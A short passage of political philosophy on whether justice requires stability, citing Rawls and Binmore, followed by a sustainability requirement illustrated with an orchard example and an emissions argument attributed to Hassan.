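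This example counts against the claim that a just arrangement must resist every disturbance. A coup that overthrows a fair government does not show that the government was unjust. Rawls made a weaker claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that a conception of justice is seriously defective if people who lived under it would not come to want to act on it. Binmore holds that an arrangement is not a real option if people have no incentive to maintain it.

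A different requirement is that a just arrangement must not destroy what its members depend on. Five people who each take ten apples and strip the orchard have treated one another equally, but if they need to eat tomorrow, the arrangement is bad for all of them. One can accept this requirement without valuing the orchard for its own sake. Hassan similarly argues that the longer people delay cutting emissions, the harsher the restrictions on individual freedom may have to become, which matters even to someone who cares only about human beings.
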